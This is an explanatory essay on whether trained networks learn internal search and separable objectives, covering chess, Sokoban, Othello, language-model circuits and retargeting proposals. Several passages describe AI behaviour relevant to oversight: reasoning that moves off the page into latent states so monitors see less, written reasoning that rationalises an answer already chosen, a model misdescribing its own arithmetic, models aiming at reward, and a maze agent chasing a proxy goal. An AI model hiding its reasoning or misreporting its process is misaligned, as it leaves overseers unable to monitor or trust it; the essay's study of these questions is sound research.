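Shah's prediction holds up well. The transformers improved with size, and the largest played far better than AlphaZero's policy network. Ruoss and colleagues report that newer transformers from the Leela team, similar in size to theirs, are stronger and need less computation. Shah also expected that adding a search would improve any such player. Leela's search does so, raising its rating by 566 points over the policy network alone, enough to score about 96% in a match between the two.

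None of this shows that the networks play without searching internally. Stockfish searched to produce the training scores, so the skill originally came from search, as it had with AlphaZero. A transformer with 16 layers could also work through a few moves before it gives its rating. The number of layers seems to matter. Among small transformers with equal numbers of parameters, one with 4 layers solved 41% of a set of puzzles and one with 8 layers solved 80%, though going from 16 layers to 32 brought no further gain. The benefit of added layers is consistent with either search or heuristics that build on one another, since both take several steps in sequence.

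### Two ways to look inside

As a network computes its answer, each layer produces many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers, such as where a rook will be two moves later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Researchers usually train a second probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If the second probe does just as well, the first probe's success came from the probe itself rather than from anything the network had learned.

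A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Activation patching* tests this directly. In chess, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and note the probability it gives to the right move.
2. Change the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the right move no longer works. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but overwrite the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones.
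4. See how far the probability of the right move falls. A large fall means that this place held information the network needed.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used both methods on Leela's policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They ran it without the engine's tree search. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test the squares one at a time.

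In one chess puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network is given the starting position and has to choose only the knight move. If it does so by looking ahead to the checkmate, the activations on h4 should be unusually important to its choice.

The researchers tested 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and a weaker network couldn't. They chose board changes that the weaker network hardly reacted to, so that shallow rules would be unlikely to explain the results. Overwriting Leela's layer 10 activations for the square of the player's second move had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the destination of the first move, had an average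 effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

They also found part of the mechanism. Transformers move information between positions through components called *attention heads*, and one head in layer 12 often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing that one connection had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Other heads followed the paths along which knights, bishops or rooks can move, and seemed to help compute what a piece would do once it reached its future square. A probe identified the destination of the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

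These results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions. The puzzles were a small set chosen for their difficulty from an initial 900,000, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary positions, where heuristics may be enough. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which is what they would call search.

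### One line or several?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which two lines of play were about equally good and Leela's network was roughly evenly split between them. Overwriting the later move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as you would expect if the network judges both lines by where they lead.

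A simpler explanation is that the probabilities of all the legal moves add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one move strengthens the others, even if nothing compares them. The head in layer 12 seemed to handle each line of play independently. So the network does process two candidate moves, and each one's probability depends partly on a later move, but it is less clear whether that dependence amounts to scoring the outcome.

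Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the probe's accuracy at that distance was low. The mechanisms varied with the type of position. One head mattered more when checkmate was near and another when it wasn't, and the effects depended on whether successive moves landed on the same square. But the same head responded to the same arrangement of moves whether it came early or late in the line, so it had learned something more general than a rule for one point in the line. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

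Minimax depends on the opponent's replies, but overwriting their squares had no significant direct effect, even though probes could read the replies from the activations. Jenner and colleagues had suggested that this is because removing Black's best reply from the computation makes White's move no worse, so the move's probability wouldn't fall. Positions where a tempting move fails only because of one reply would avoid this problem. If the network takes replies into account, overwriting the square of that reply should make it play the tempting move.

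### A right answer that the network discards

Look-ahead can also work properly without determining the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network with a method called the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. The network's rating stayed near 1,000 through the middle layers, then climbed from 1,117 to 2,268 over the last three. In one puzzle, its preferred move changed from a queen move to greedy captures, then to checks, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the correct knight sacrifice. Much of this progression looks like a series of increasingly good heuristics.

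The researchers then collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. In nearly half of them, the winning line ended in checkmate. They repeated the earlier patching and probing experiments on these puzzles and found the look-ahead still working. A probe decoded the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved.

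The network seems to have discarded these moves because it favored safe play. Most of them were sacrifices, checks or captures, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Its later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed, but to miss 129 it had previously solved.

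This caution did not match what the network was trained to do, which was to reproduce the results of a tree search. When the researchers ran that search on the puzzles the network had failed, the right move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average. Playing safe presumably works well in most games, but the network also did it in positions where it was a mistake.

Leela's network also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the failed puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. Using this output to choose a move requires running the network again on the position after each legal move, and Leela plays better that way, with a tournament rating of 2418 rather than 2292. So the network contains an explicit score for positions, but its choice of move doesn't reliably follow that score. The coin-game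 agent that ran through the wall had a similar mismatch between its two outputs.

I would expect neither side in 2019 to have been fully satisfied with this network.

The network looks ahead, so it does more than react to the current board, but heuristics sometimes override its look-ahead. Under the 2019 definition, it has several candidates and at least one explicit score, but no one has proved that the score determines which candidate it picks. Cruz suggested testing such networks on chess with slightly different rules. If the look-ahead works out consequences, its conclusions should change when a new rule alters where a line of play leads, even if the pieces are in a familiar pattern.

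### An agent that uses time to think

The evidence for learned search is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

In January 2019, five months before "Risks from Learned Optimization" came out, *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) described a network that learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The network had no simulator of the game and no built-in planning procedure, but it had a memory and ran its three layers three times before each move, using the same weights each time. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, while a design with built-in forward simulation solved 84%.

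Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behavior. They tested whether the agent could handle new levels, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute, and it did all three. The third result is the most telling, because seeing the same board again helps a process that improves its answer step by step but not a fixed table of responses. It was several years before anyone showed what the network was doing with the extra time.

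For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own version of the network. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without the extra time, the agent tended to push the first box onto a target too early and block the rest of the level.

They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. This happened mostly at the start of levels, and the plan that probes could read improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait six steps before it moved removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, those agents replaced many of the circles with waiting, so training had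 apparently taught the network to delay acting while it planned.

### How the Sokoban network makes a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained a probe to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Drawn as arrows on the board, the probe's predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had moved.

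The routes grew from both ends, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grew at once. Some changed as they grew. In one level, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the routes became steadily better predictions of its later actions.

To check that the routes controlled behavior, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels, each with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and point toward the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random edits of the same size. In a similar set of 200 levels, it pushed a box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

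Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the weights themselves. The network stores its plan in grids that match the board, and each grid stands for a direction. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. The plan develops in stages:

1. **Starting.** The network puts high numbers next to the boxes and targets.
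2. **Extending.** Each time the layers run, the same small set of weights extends a route by a square or so. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes tend to turn only when the way ahead is blocked.
3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets contribute negative numbers, which keep a route from running through them.
4. **Backtracking.** If a route hits a wall, the negative numbers spread back along it and weaken it, so that another route can take over. When the researchers made the numbers at one wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.
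5. **Choosing.** If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the one that starts slightly stronger soon wins. When the researchers removed the weights between the two directions, both routes stayed active.
6. **Acting.** Other grids pick out the next move at the agent's own position.

Separate grids store later moves, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and then another box down across the same square. Erasing the information the 59 planning grids carried over from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 grids. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately.

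### Does the Sokoban network meet the definition?

The two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues reached different conclusions. In 2024, they defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this. They had looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. Also, the levels where the network needed more thinking time were not the ones where A* search had to examine more positions.

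In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that their work settles "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They now treated the numbers in the planning grids as the missing values. Targets spread positive numbers along the routes, obstacles spread negative ones, and the network chooses the stronger route.

This is the best match so far to what the 2019 paper described. The network holds several candidate routes at once, then keeps one and drops the others. The scoring is harder to judge because routes compete square by square, and no part of the network seems to collect finished plans and compare their results. The scores also don't reflect the length of a route, although each step reduces the agent's reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because that one connects first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Its preference for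 short routes is therefore built into the way it searches and doesn't show up in the scores.

To test whether the scores reflect consequences, a level could offer two equally long and equally clear routes for a box, one of which would trap a second box. If the score for that route falls while the agent is standing still, the score depends on what the route leads to. The 2024 experiments already hint at this, because edits to a box's direction usually failed if the push would have led to an obvious dead end. The researchers warned that the edits might have failed because they changed only one square and left the rest of the old plan in place.

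The case also shows that "search" and "heuristics" are not clear opposites. Each weight in the mechanism implements something like a local rule, such as extending a route into the next free square. The network applies these rules repeatedly across the board and over time, which produces backtracking and a choice between routes. The network and its training had the features that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favor learned search, including memory and a great variety of levels, and the network could reuse the same weights at every step. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without the loop, and in a network with the loop that played a small version of Pac-Man. They left open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

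### Local rules in Othello

The clearest finding on the other side comes from Othello, where players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Othello-GPT is an 8-layer transformer that receives the list of moves so far, but not the board, and predicts which moves are legal next. It therefore has to compute who owns each square from the moves.

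A short, exact algorithm can work out an Othello board by starting from the opening position and applying the rules of the game to each move in turn. jylin04 (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence that the network instead uses many independent heuristics, each limited to a small part of the board. For example, one might infer who owns a square from whether a few nearby squares have been played, and in what order. The evidence in this interim report did not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm, but jylin04's best guess was that it had learned only the heuristics.

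This poses a problem for the argument that training prefers short descriptions, because a compact program for the task exists and the network seems to have learned something much longer. But replaying a game takes up to 60 updates in a row, and the network has only eight layers, so it couldn't run the compact program in that form. One commenter thought it plausible that a bag of heuristics was close to the best this design could do. That fits Vendrov's point that a fixed limit on sequential steps can matter more than the length of the code.

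Othello-GPT is much weaker evidence about whether networks learn to search. It was trained to predict legal moves, whether or not they are good, so it did not need to compare or score the positions they lead to. It clearly does not meet the 2019 definition, because it has no plans to choose among and shows no sign of an objective for scoring them.

Two changes to the network would make Othello a better test. Researchers could add a loop, as in the Sokoban agent, and see whether the network learns to replay the game instead of using the local rules. They could also train it to win, then use patching to check whether its choice of move depends on squares that matter only several moves later. If a looped network that plays well still showed no such dependence, that would be much stronger evidence for Shah's view than the current network can provide.

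## What has been found inside language models

Othello-GPT is built like a small language model, with moves in place of words, and jylin04's best guess was that it runs on local rules. Researchers have also asked whether the language models people use every day rely on such rules or on search. Shah, Barnett and their critics argued mostly about agents in games, but their views apply here too. If the bundle of heuristics view is right, a language model should reach its answers by adding up many partial rules. If the learned search view is right, a capable model should at some point compare candidate answers or plans before it settles on one, which it could do in two different places.

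### One pass and many

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one new token per *forward pass*, in which the layers run in order and the last one gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A search could take place within a single forward pass, where only the activations would show it. It could also run across many passes through the model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that it produces and then reads back.

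A model can take many more steps in sequence by writing text than it can while computing a single token. In an ordinary transformer, a later token can draw on what the lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but nothing flows from a late layer back to an early one except through a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through the text at some point. A network with 100 layers can apply 100 layers in sequence for one token, and up to 100,000 over a thousand tokens. However, each written token conveys only about 17 bits if it is chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000.

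### Subtraction by partial rules

The best evidence for heuristics within a forward pass comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. In Llama 3 8B, the model they examined most closely, they traced most of the computation to about 1.5% of the neurons in each middle and late layer.

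Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern in the numbers, and no single rule determines the answer. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range a little more likely. If another neuron did the same for answers ending in 8, the two together would most favor 158, 168 and 178. A third neuron that favored answers near 160 would then be enough to put 158 ahead.

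Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into recognizable types. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type's rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model's mistakes also looked like the result of a vote among rules. Plenty of rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but in total they gave the right answer slightly less support.

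Nikankin and colleagues checked saved versions of another model, Pythia, and found that rough rules already accounted for most of its accuracy in the earliest version that could do arithmetic well. Training gradually refined these rules rather than replacing them with a proper method.

Pencil-and-paper subtraction is a short program, but training again produced something much longer. Othello-GPT had too few layers to replay a game move by move, but that kind of explanation is weaker here, because subtracting three-digit numbers takes only three steps with borrowing and Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. Tokenization may explain the result instead, since the model receives any number up to 1,000 as a single token and never gets the digits separately. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time might learn something else.

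Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar mixture. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that it adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining them gives 95. (Asked how it got the answer, Haiku described carrying the one, as a schoolchild would.)

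The rule for 6 and 9 was unexpectedly active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because counting 36 years from 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. The 2019 paper's toy model assumed that a heuristic tuned for one type of task doesn't help with any other. Since this rule helps with several, variety in the training data need not push a network away from heuristics as strongly as the toy model implies.

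To test whether networks search when a task requires it, researchers need tasks where the next word depends on something the model will write later. Addition problems can't test this because they involve no choice between options.

### A rhyme picked before the line

Planning ahead can help a model write the second line of a rhyming couplet. The model could improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, but there may be none that fits the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

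To see how Haiku produced the second line, the researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million *features*, units that often stand for a recognizable concept. They traced which features influenced which, then checked the result by changing activations in the original network. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the rhyme, favoring phrases such as "like a" that lead naturally to an animal.

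When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, Haiku rearranged the sentence so that the line ended with the inserted word. One attempt with "rabbit" produced a line about a "timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents something a little broader than the word. In the carrot poem, such a change had an effect only at the line break. Haiku therefore made the choice in one forward pass, and later passes used it although no written token revealed it.

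This is strong evidence that a model trained to predict the next token can plan ahead, but it is less clear how often it does so. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Haiku sometimes writes without planning or because their features missed some of the plans. Their method satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes.

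*What's the Plan?* (2026) extends the finding to many other language models, using much simpler tests. Its case studies cover rhymes and answers to questions, where a later word can constrain an earlier one. For instance, a model that is going to answer "elephant" needs to write "an" first. In both tasks, changing the activations changed the rhyme or the answer, and the circuits resembled those in Haiku.

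A network can plan toward a target without searching over possible targets. The planned word in a couplet works rather like the distance in the ball-throwing formula, in that you can replace it even though nothing compares alternatives. Haiku did have two candidate words active at once, which is one ingredient of search. But the sound of "grab it" could have activated both by association, and Haiku could have used the one with the stronger association. Nobody has shown that the network worked out what line each word would lead to and chose the better line, as a search would.

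### Attention as a step of gradient descent

The 2019 paper counted gradient descent as an optimizer, so there would be good reason to call a network that ran gradient descent internally a mesa-optimizer. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) how a transformer could do this. Their work bears on what a network does with the examples in its prompt, a question that arose with GPT-3 in 2020.

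Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the network has to predict the $y$ that goes with a new $x$. You could fit a straight line through zero, $y = wx$, by starting from $w = 0$ and taking one step of gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors. With a step size of $\eta$, this gives

$$w = \eta \sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \qquad wx = \eta \sum_i (x_i x)\, y_i$$

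If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the step size is 0.2, then $w = 0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$, and the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6. A simplified attention layer also computes the right-hand formula. It multiplies the new $x$ by each earlier $x_i$ and uses the results to weight the corresponding $y_i$. One layer can therefore carry out one step, and a stack of layers can carry out several. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on problems like this, the trained weights behaved much like the ones they had worked out by hand. A follow-up from the same year, *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, used the 2019 term in its title.

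The result weakens the objection that half a search algorithm is useless, because a single layer already improves the prediction and each further layer can improve it again. But this depends on how close attention already is to a step of gradient descent, and most search procedures are not that close to an operation the network already has.

Whether the network is an optimizer depends partly on how you describe it. You can describe one step as adjusting $w$ to reduce an error or as averaging earlier answers according to a simple rule, and the arithmetic is identical. Shah had said in 2019 that even gradient descent didn't look like search to him. In any case, the objective here is to fit the examples in the prompt, which is what the developers trained the network to do, and the network isn't planning anything.

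### Finding a path through a graph

Route-finding is a clearer case of search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a start point, a goal and a list of one-way connections between points. Each transformer had to name, in a single forward pass, the next point on a path to the goal. A problem's *lookahead* is roughly how many steps you have to follow the branches before you can tell which one is right.

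Performance depended heavily on the training data. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only a step or two away, and a transformer trained on these did badly even when the lookahead was five. The researchers then built graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and shortcuts didn't help. A six-layer transformer learned to solve these almost perfectly.

They worked out the transformer's method by disturbing one connection in the network at a time. For each point in the graph, the transformer keeps a set of other points reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets. If you can get from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5, the merged set records that you can get from 1 to 5. The distance covered can double at every layer, so six layers could in theory cover 64 steps. The same method would have solved the 2,000-junction maze in 18 rounds with enough memory.

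This network evaluates many routes in parallel and picks a step that leads to the goal, so it comes close to the 2019 definition of an optimizer. The main difference is that the goal is part of each problem it is given. This makes it more like Barnett's route planner, which can plan a route to Paris or anywhere else, than a system with an objective of its own.

With the number of layers fixed at eight, the share of training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the transformers wider didn't reliably help. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone would probably not produce robust search, although they said that much larger models, or ones that reuse their layers, might behave differently.

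Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain part of the difficulty in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their networks had to decide whether two points are connected. The researchers proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve this task exactly if no two connected points are more than $3^L$ steps apart, which is 27 steps for three layers. Training on graphs within that limit pushes the model toward the exact method, while training on graphs beyond it pushes the model toward a crude rule based on how many direct connections each point has, presumably because well-connected points tend to belong to the same large cluster. When the researchers removed the graphs beyond the limit, ordinary transformers learned the exact method as well.

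That complicates the 2019 argument that demanding and varied tasks favor search. In a network with a fixed number of layers, tasks that are too demanding favor heuristics, because the network can't complete the search. Ordinary text probably resembles the random graphs more than the carefully built ones, since most next words don't depend on anything many steps away. If so, there is good reason to doubt that a network trained on ordinary text learns to search within a single forward pass.

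### Searching in writing

The doubters have a much weaker case about the text that models write. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and these models often try an approach, find an error and start again. On a math problem, a model might write that it will try induction, notice that the argument fails at the second step, and switch to a proof by contradiction. Both the candidate methods and the reason for dropping one appear in the text.

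Whether this meets the 2019 definition depends partly on what counts as the system, because the search has to be internal to it. If the system is only the network, the text lies outside it. But the network reads the text back at every step and uses it as working memory, so it seems more natural to count the text as part of the system. The objective is explicit too, because the user often states it in plain English, but it is the objective of only one task. Whatever leads a model to take up some requests and refuse others lies in its parameters and needn't appear in the text.

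Forward passes also do most of the selecting when a model writes out a search, much as Barnett had said of people. Suppose a model considers eight approaches to a proof and keeps one, which supplies three bits of selection. If the finished proof has 1,000 tokens, and each forward pass narrows four plausible tokens to one, the passes supply 2,000 bits, though the choice of approach may still determine whether the proof works.

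The written comparison may not determine the choice. *What's the Plan?* cites experiments in which researchers nudged a model toward a wrong answer and the model wrote out reasoning that justified it. The suggested answer must have been influencing the model before the reasoning began. A list of options could likewise rationalize a choice already made. Researchers can check this by editing the text to reverse the verdict on one option. If the model still makes the same choice, the comparison did not determine it.

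Saparov and colleagues also trained small transformers to write out their search steps, exploring a graph one point at a time and backing up at dead ends. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tested, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. These results don't establish a limit on today's models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of logic puzzles and generalization, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

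Nobody in the 2019 and 2020 exchanges seems to have predicted that the clearest search in a trained network would appear in written reasoning that people could read. Hubinger and colleagues did expect memory to favor learned search, and written reasoning is a kind of memory. The nearest thing to a forecast came in Shah's exchange of June 2020 about a giant predictive model with an interface for tasks. That description fits the language models that followed well, though Shah counted such a model as a mesa-optimizer only in his own, looser sense. Mikulik later co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with many others. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers watch written reasoning for signs of intended misbehavior.

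### Reasoning that stays off the page

This readable form of search may not last. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models reason without writing anything down. This ability improves as *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text, falls. The main stage of training lowers perplexity, so the researchers expect written reasoning to reveal less as models improve. Some changes to a network's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning can also give models more control over what their reasoning shows.

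Draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a compatible conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models, reporting in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

This became a public argument because of Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) described reports that the model uses *recurrent depth*, meaning it runs the same layers several times before each token. Such looping would give a hidden search the same two advantages as in the Sokoban network, reusable weights and more steps to run in.

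OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. How reassuring that is depends on how the network searches. A network that explores one step per layer can search at most twice as far with twice the layers, but a network that merges routes, as Saparov's transformers did, could in principle square its reach, from 64 steps with six layers to 4,096 with twelve.

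OpenAI also denied that the new design was responsible. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, it attributed the change to greater general capability. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka similarly argued, in an article Wallstreetcn published in Chinese, that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out fewer intermediate steps.

If Raschka is right, Astra needs less trial and error because of its training, like the child who had practiced her logic puzzles. Less written search would then mean less search overall, which would support Shah's view. The other possibility is that the search has moved into the forward pass, as the 2019 authors would have expected. Testing how well a model does without writing can't distinguish these possibilities, because it should do well in either case. Some developers are also experimenting with *latent* chains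 of thought, which *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes as keeping the intermediate steps as internal states and never turning them into words. A search done this way could be as long as a written one and as hard to read as a forward pass.

### How to recognize search in a forward pass

You can test a large language model on the graph problems by putting them into ordinary sentences. Saparov and colleagues did so with made-up categories, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". The model gets a set of such rules with two possible first steps, A and B. Each starts a chain of five links, but only A's chain reaches the conclusion. The model has to name the correct first step immediately, without writing anything else.

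If the last links are changed so that B's chain reaches the conclusion and A's doesn't, the links near the start stay the same, so a rule that uses only the first step will make the same choice as before. A model that switches to B has used information from five links away.

Switching isn't enough to show search, because a model could trace a single chain backward from the conclusion, much as Haiku wrote backward from its rhyme. The activations would also have to contain an estimate for each of the two options, and the choice would have to depend on how the estimates compare. Researchers could look for these estimates with probes and then overwrite only the one for the losing option. If the model searches, raising that estimate should make it choose the losing option without changing the other estimate. Checking that the other estimate stays the same would address the simpler explanation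 that Cruz's chess results left open.

Poems allow a similar test. The prompt could include a rule that makes it impossible to write a sensible second line ending in "rabbit", chosen so that the problem becomes apparent only when one tries to write the line. If the rule weakens the "rabbit" features at the line break, the network has probably considered how a line ending in that word would go. If the features stay as strong as before and the line comes out badly, the network picked the rhyme by association.

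Running both tests on a looped transformer and on an ordinary one with the same perplexity would help settle the argument about Astra. If only the looped model compares the options, its design allows a search that the ordinary model doesn't run.

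## Whether a network's objective can be separated from the rest of it

A network could compare plans before every choice and still have no separable objective. Its preferences might affect which plans it comes up with, how it predicts their results and when it stops looking, much as Leela's caution affects which moves its later layers favor. Conversely, the ball-throwing formula has a target you can change, but it never searches. Shah's 2019 doubt that networks would have "two clean parts", an objective and the capabilities that serve it, is therefore separate from the question of whether they search.

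### Reading an objective and replacing it

Researchers can test for a separable objective in two ways. They can try to read the objective by finding a part of the network that predicts what the network will pursue in situations they have never tried. They can also overwrite that part with a different objective and check whether the network pursues the new one as skillfully as the old.

An objective that can be read from a system may not control what the system does. The coin-game agent ran straight past the spot that its critic rated highest, so changing the critic's ratings might not have changed the agent's behavior. It is also possible to steer a system without learning what it would have done otherwise, as a rider can with a horse.

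The condition about skill is needed because damage also changes behavior. If you edit a chess network and it starts to lose, it may now be playing to lose, or you may have broken it. A network that is playing to lose should give its pieces away efficiently, while a broken one will sometimes win by accident. Retraining doesn't count as replacing the objective, because gradient descent can change any part of a network and could produce new behavior whether or not the old objective was separate from the rest.

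### Retargeting the search

In 2019, one commenter hoped that researchers could factor a searching network into pieces. John Wentworth turned that hope into a proposal called "retarget the search" in 2022. It assumes that a capable network will contain both a general-purpose search that accepts many different targets and an internal concept of something developers would be happy to aim the search at, such as what the network's user intends. Researchers would find both and point the search at the concept.

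Researchers would change only the outermost target. If the system runs a warehouse, they might replace "ship as many parcels as possible" with "do what the manager intends", but still let the system search for a route for each forklift. On this view, retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem, but developers would still have to choose the right concept, which is the outer alignment problem.

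The commenter who thought search would take too much computation also asked why, if researchers can replace whatever part of the system picks its targets with a fixed concept and keep the system as capable as before, gradient descent hadn't already done the same with the concept of reward. A system that aims at reward should score very well in training. If training instead left a complicated target-picking part in place, the system may need that part to perform well. This is a good reason to expect that replacing it would make the system less capable, though the argument assumes that gradient descent could have found the simpler design. Some language models also do seem to aim at reward, at least some of the time.

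The same commenter preferred safety methods that still help when interpretability tools are poor. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Even if one system could only show that certain neurons in its opponent are active, it could still point out that the opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting needs better tools, because researchers have to know exactly which part of the network to overwrite and what to replace it with.

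The proposal's defender expected that a person whose search was stuck on one target would pursue it single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal person. So a successful replacement might also remove the habits and competing aims that had restrained the system. Choosing the right concept therefore matters more when the method works better.

Hubinger's main worry was about a different design, in which the objective changes in a feedback loop with the search. For example, a research system looking for a cheaper battery might find that better measurements would help, so it adopts the aim of getting better instruments. While searching for instruments, it finds that it needs money, and so on. You might be able to read its current aim, but that aim comes from the last search and will shape the next one. If you overwrite it, the next round may overwrite your edit. A lasting change would require editing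 the process that produces new aims, which includes the search. Hubinger pointed out that such a system's capabilities would still come from search. The system could therefore confirm the 2019 paper's prediction about learned search, even though the tools that the prediction was supposed to make possible wouldn't work on it.

### An agent that looks for cheese

The most direct attempt at both tests used a much simpler system, a network with 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

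In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first studied the agent's behavior in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, the researchers could predict which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. The agent can't walk through walls, so this distance is a poor guide to how long the trip will take. Seeing cheese nearby seems to make the agent more likely to pursue it.

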